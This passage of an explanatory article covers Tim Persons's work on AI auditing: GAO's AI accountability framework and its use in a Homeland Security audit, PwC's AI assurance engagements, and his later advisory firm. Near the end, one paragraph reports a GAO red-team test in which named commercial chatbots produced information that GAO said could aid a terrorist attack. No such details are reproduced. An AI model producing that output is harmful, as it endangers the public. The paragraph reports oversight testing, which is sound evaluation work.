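- The United Kingdom's data protection regulator released guidance in July 2020 that included a method for auditing AI.
- The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a paper on auditing machine learning in October 2020.

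Ariga made the narrower claim in AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility* that the framework was the first to turn such aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. Even that is doubtful, given the earlier work by auditors and the intelligence office. The framework may, however, have been the first guide of its kind for auditing AI across the US government.

### The Homeland Security audit and later use

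GAO first applied the framework in an audit of the Department of Homeland Security, GAO director Candice Wright told Federal News Network. The department's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them in cybersecurity. When GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined those two, officials admitted that one was not AI.

The other was a tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats, so that the department does not share it unnecessarily. GAO chose 11 of the 31 key practices to suit the tool and its early stage of adoption, and rated each on a five-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The department had fully implemented four and had made varying progress on five. It had not implemented the other two, which were to document the sources of the data used to develop the tool and to assess the reliability of those data.

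GAO made eight recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. The department finished the required steps in January 2025, and GAO has closed all eight recommendations as implemented. For example, the department now tracks false detections on a dashboard and has a written schedule for monitoring the tool.

The framework therefore helped auditors find real gaps and get an agency to close them. However, GAO based its ratings on documents and interviews, and most of the fixes were new documents or procedures. These changes make the tool easier to oversee, but GAO published no before-and-after figures showing that the tool became more accurate.

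There is little evidence of wider use. In August 2021, a GAO analyst's email, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), brought the framework to the attention of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drafting its own guide to AI risks. In early 2026, GAO was still recommending the framework to agencies and suggested that it could help the Department of Veterans Affairs, but this was advice rather than a second audit.

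### Limits

Agencies do not have to follow the framework, and GAO cannot force them to accept its recommendations. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions, by contrast, set requirements for government departments. The framework also leaves out specific criteria for cybersecurity and privacy risks, so auditors need other standards for those.

Getting access to the systems is a more serious difficulty, because many agencies buy AI from companies that don't want outsiders to see their code or training data. The data sometimes include private records, such as patients' files. GAO advised agencies to write access rights into their contracts. Canada's government, for example, keeps the right to examine and test proprietary systems when an audit requires it. Without such a clause, an agency may be unable to answer many of the framework's questions. Participants in GAO's forum warned that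 even with full access, some systems are too opaque to analyze directly, and auditors may lack the expertise to try.

GAO also wrote the framework before today's general-purpose models, for the machine learning of 2021, when an agency would typically build or buy a system for one purpose. Much of it still applies, including clear goals, assigned responsibility and human supervision. The practices on data and drift are harder to apply. An agency that rents a general-purpose model may not know what data the developer used, and without knowing that, it cannot measure drift from the training data. Staff may use the same model to summarize letters, write code and answer questions from the public, and each use needs its own test of acceptable performance. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the agency has to repeat those tests.

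## AI assurance at PwC from 2023, and his own firm from 2026

Persons joined PwC in January 2023. GAO's organization chart for June 2022 still listed him as Chief Scientist. He announced the new job in a LinkedIn post on January 12, as Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. He became a partner in Digital Assurance and Transparency, a business that assesses clients' data, technology and internal controls.

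In the post, he said he wanted to "bring assurance in and for artificial intelligence, machine learning, and digital ecosystems". PwC (2023) gave his hiring as an example of its investment in a growing business, whose clients wanted to stay ahead of competitors, manage risks and comply with regulations. Wes Bricker, who led the firm's Trust Solutions division, praised his experience of building trust at GAO.

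### His roles and titles

In 2023 Persons was leading the development of assurance services for AI, data and algorithms, according to a conference biography in the American Accounting Association's *Speaker Profiles*. His O'Reilly biography lists him as AI Leader for PwC's Next Generation Audit program by July 2024. PwC Australia says the program automates manual steps in the firm's own audits and uses AI agents to help auditors spot problems as they arise.

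Auditors also have to check the AI tools they use. George Botic, then acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, cited a survey in which 21 percent of firms already used generative AI. According to the law firm King & Spalding, he warned that it can miss context or make things up, and asked how auditors would validate its output. Remarks published in the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) favored rules proportionate to the risk over barriers that would keep useful tools out of audits.

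Sources differ on his title. The National Academy of Public Administration calls him a principal in an older profile and a partner in its current list of his posts. Both probably describe the same rank, since US accounting firms often use "principal" for part-owners who are not certified public accountants. An undated biography, ISC2's *Dr. Tim Mark Persons*, calls him PwC's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. That is probably wrong, at least for the firm as a whole, because PwC gave that job to Dan Priest in July 2024, and HR Brew's *PwC appoints its first US chief AI officer* (2024) describes Priest as the first to hold it in the United States.

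Persons was also a founding member of PwC's Global Clinical Advisory Board, a group of health professionals who advise the firm's clients, according to The Org's *Tim Persons*. In PwC's promotional video *Global clinical advisory board* (2025), he said no other global services firm had such a range of medical specialists.

His O'Reilly biography calls him a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together companies, universities and other outside groups to support the institute, a government body. The Academy's current profile makes the larger claim that he was a founding member of the institute itself.

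### What he said about trust, boards and audit

In *Generative AI in the Real World*, a 33-minute podcast interview, Lorica and Persons (2024) discussed how companies adopt AI. The publisher's summary paraphrases the conversation, so it is a guide to Persons's views but not his exact words.

Persons thought the main obstacle was trust, meaning getting employees and executives comfortable with the technology. Companies were adopting AI faster in back-office work, where the risks were lower. They also needed rules for their data. A well-written policy was not enough unless people followed it, just as an auditor distinguishes between a control that exists on paper and one that works.

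He was wary of judging a language model by test scores alone. He said that companies could measure these models, but that the results had to be interpreted in light of the problem at hand, and that AI in a car is different from AI in a medical system. He had told Congress much the same in 2018. If he is right, a general certificate that an AI system is "trustworthy" has little value, because an examiner has to know how people will use the system.

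Persons also wanted companies to give staff a safe place to experiment, so that they would not turn to tools outside the company's control. His example was My AI, PwC's training program. PwC was preparing to give ChatGPT Enterprise to 100,000 workers, according to CIO Dive. He was also optimistic about the technology, saying that people had seen its floor and not its ceiling.

Persons's work for boards is less well documented. The Academy's current profile says he wrote guidance for audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors, and co-authored PwC's "flagship AI governance publications". It also says the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, now cite these publications. PwC's *Oversight in the AI era* (2025), which sets out six areas of AI risk for audit committees, would fit the description.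 But the profile gives no titles, so readers cannot confirm his authorship or look up the citations.

### How an AI assurance engagement works

PwC launched Assurance for AI in the United States on June 3, 2025, almost two and a half years after Persons joined the firm. PwC (2025) called it the first service of its kind and named Jenn Kosar as the firm's US AI Assurance Leader. The announcement does not mention Persons, so his part in the service is unclear.

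Some of the work is preparatory, such as telling a company privately how ready it is for an examination. The formal product is the AI Risk Report. According to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*, the firm prepares it under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. Accountants also use AICPA standards to report on data security at cloud companies. Such an examination typically has five steps, shown here for an imaginary company that uses AI to screen loan applications for banks.

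1. The company makes a claim. Its managers describe the system and state in writing that it meets certain criteria. Here they claim that, from January to June, an employee reviewed every rejection before the applicant heard of it.
2. The company and the accountant agree on the criteria, which have to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and available to the report's readers. "Staff supervise the model responsibly" is too vague to test. "A named employee records a decision on every rejection" is not. PwC says its criteria cover governance, risk management, security, privacy, and the development and deployment of models.
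3. The accountant tests the evidence. They first ask whether the review would catch bad rejections if staff carried it out as described, and then whether staff did so. Suppose there were 8,000 rejections and the accountant checks 60 at random. If staff had skipped 5 percent of the reviews, the chance of finding no gaps in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. If one review is missing, the accountant can only be similarly confident that the rate is below about 8 percent.
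4. The accountant writes the report. In a full examination, they give an opinion on whether the claim is correct in all important respects. This gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. A review involves less work, and the accountant says only whether anything came up that would require changing the claim. Serious failures lead to a qualified or adverse opinion, and if the company withholds evidence, the accountant may refuse to give one.
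5. Users decide how far to rely on it. Accountants write some reports for anyone to read and restrict others to people who know the system and the criteria, such as customers and regulators. PwC's page describes likely buyers, including companies that sell AI products and companies whose boards, auditors or regulators are asking how they govern and test their AI, but does not specify who may rely on an AI Risk Report.

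The clean sample in this example shows that the reviews took place, but not how well they were done. The sample would still be clean if an employee had approved every rejection after looking at it for four seconds. To support a claim about results, such as an error rate below 2 percent, the accountant would have to recheck the decisions.

In its marketing, PwC UK (2025) described its new product as assurance over "relevant AI controls", meaning the procedures a company uses to manage its AI. PwC goes further on its US page, where it says the reports provide clear evidence that companies manage their systems to produce reliable outcomes. An opinion on controls alone supports that claim only indirectly.

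### How it differs from a GAO audit

| | AI Risk Report | GAO audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client, usually the company that runs or sells the system | Congress, through GAO's budget |
| Who decides what to examine | The client and PwC, by contract | Congress or the Comptroller General proposes the subject; GAO settles the questions |
| Who sees the result | The client and the readers the report allows | Congress and, in most cases, the public |
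| Access | What the client provides under the contract | A legal right to federal agencies' records, but no general right to a vendor's code |

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. GAO published this finding, whereas a private client could have kept a similar one to itself.

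In November 2026, GAO published the results of a test of commercial chatbots, which it identified by name. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that GAO said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO tested the chatbots' output, which an opinion on their developers' internal procedures might not cover.

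The private auditor does have one advantage over GAO. A developer that wants a favorable report has a reason to give the auditor access to its code, training records and staff. GAO has trouble getting that access when an agency buys its AI from a company.

### Objections and the profession's replies

PwC is paid by the company it examines and would like that company to hire it again. Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, and the profession uses rules to limit it. An accountant who gives an opinion must be independent of the client, and other accountants review samples of each firm's work.

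The risk is greater when a firm also sells advice. PwC UK says its formal assurance is "distinct from" its advisory work on AI risks and controls. But PwC also markets AI transformation as a combination of governance, security and independent assurance, built in from the start. A firm that designed a client's controls and then gave an opinion on them would be assessing its own work. The profession's rules restrict this, but an outside reader may struggle to tell what else the firm has done for the client.

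Independence rules also do not prevent companies from choosing which systems are examined. The United States has no general law requiring companies to have their AI examined, so a company can submit only its best-run system and stop the examination if the early results look bad. A favorable report may be accurate about the system it covers but reveal little about the rest of the company's AI.

Critics also object that the criteria are unsettled. An accountant can check whether a model meets a given fairness criterion but cannot decide which criterion is fair. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 500 in the first group and 300 in the second would repay. A model that approves exactly those 800 people makes no errors in either group, so it passes a test of equal accuracy. But it approves 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, so it fails a test of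 equal approval rates.

The profession responds by disclosing the criteria so that readers can judge them. This makes a single report easier to interpret, but two companies with favorable reports may have met quite different standards. PwC's *Competing on trust in the age of AI* calls for "interoperable standards", which would make such comparisons easier. Even financial auditing, which is much older, has no settled definition of quality. Botic proposed a starting point for a shared definition, based on independence, competence, performance and outcomes.

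Finally, an AI system can change after the accountant has finished. A report covering January to June might reach a bank in August, and by November the company could have replaced the model. PwC offers to repeat its reports at intervals that suit their users, and it advocates continuous assurance, which uses up-to-date data instead of occasional snapshots. Accountants can also test the company's procedures for approving changes, which may stay the same even if the model changes.

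That last reply works best when the company controls its own updates. If it rents the model from a developer, it may learn of a change late or not at all. Continuous monitoring would help, as long as someone independent checks it and tells users when a result falls outside the limits.

None of this shows whether assurance makes AI safer. That would require comparing failures in examined systems with failures in similar unexamined ones, and PwC's public descriptions of its service include no such comparison. The trade article *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients* suggested that the service might ease worries about errors and privacy, but said many companies were still struggling to earn a return on AI.

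### Beowulf

Persons left PwC in 2026 and founded an advisory firm, according to his National Academy of Public Administration profile. The firm is named Beowulf Technologies in the profile's biography and Beowulf Strategy, LLC in its list of his posts. One may be a trading name, or he may have renamed the firm.

By his account, the firm advises boards, chief executives and government leaders on AI strategy, investment and risk. He also runs retreats where boards move money away from "low-value experimentation" and set rules for responsible use of AI. He sounded more open to experiments in his 2024 interview, but even then he separated research, where he thought return on investment was a poor measure, from development, where he thought companies should start to expect a return.

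Advice of this kind is not assurance, so he is free to help a client design its AI program.

Persons says he advises leadership teams responsible for more than $22 billion in enterprise value, which is roughly the value of a company's shares and debt minus its cash. This figure measures the size of his clients, not his firm's revenue or the effect of his advice, and one large company could account for most of it. He also says that at PwC he built and led an AI business "at eight-figure scale", which would mean at least $10 million if it refers to annual revenue. The profile contains no client names and no explanation of how he arrived at either figure.
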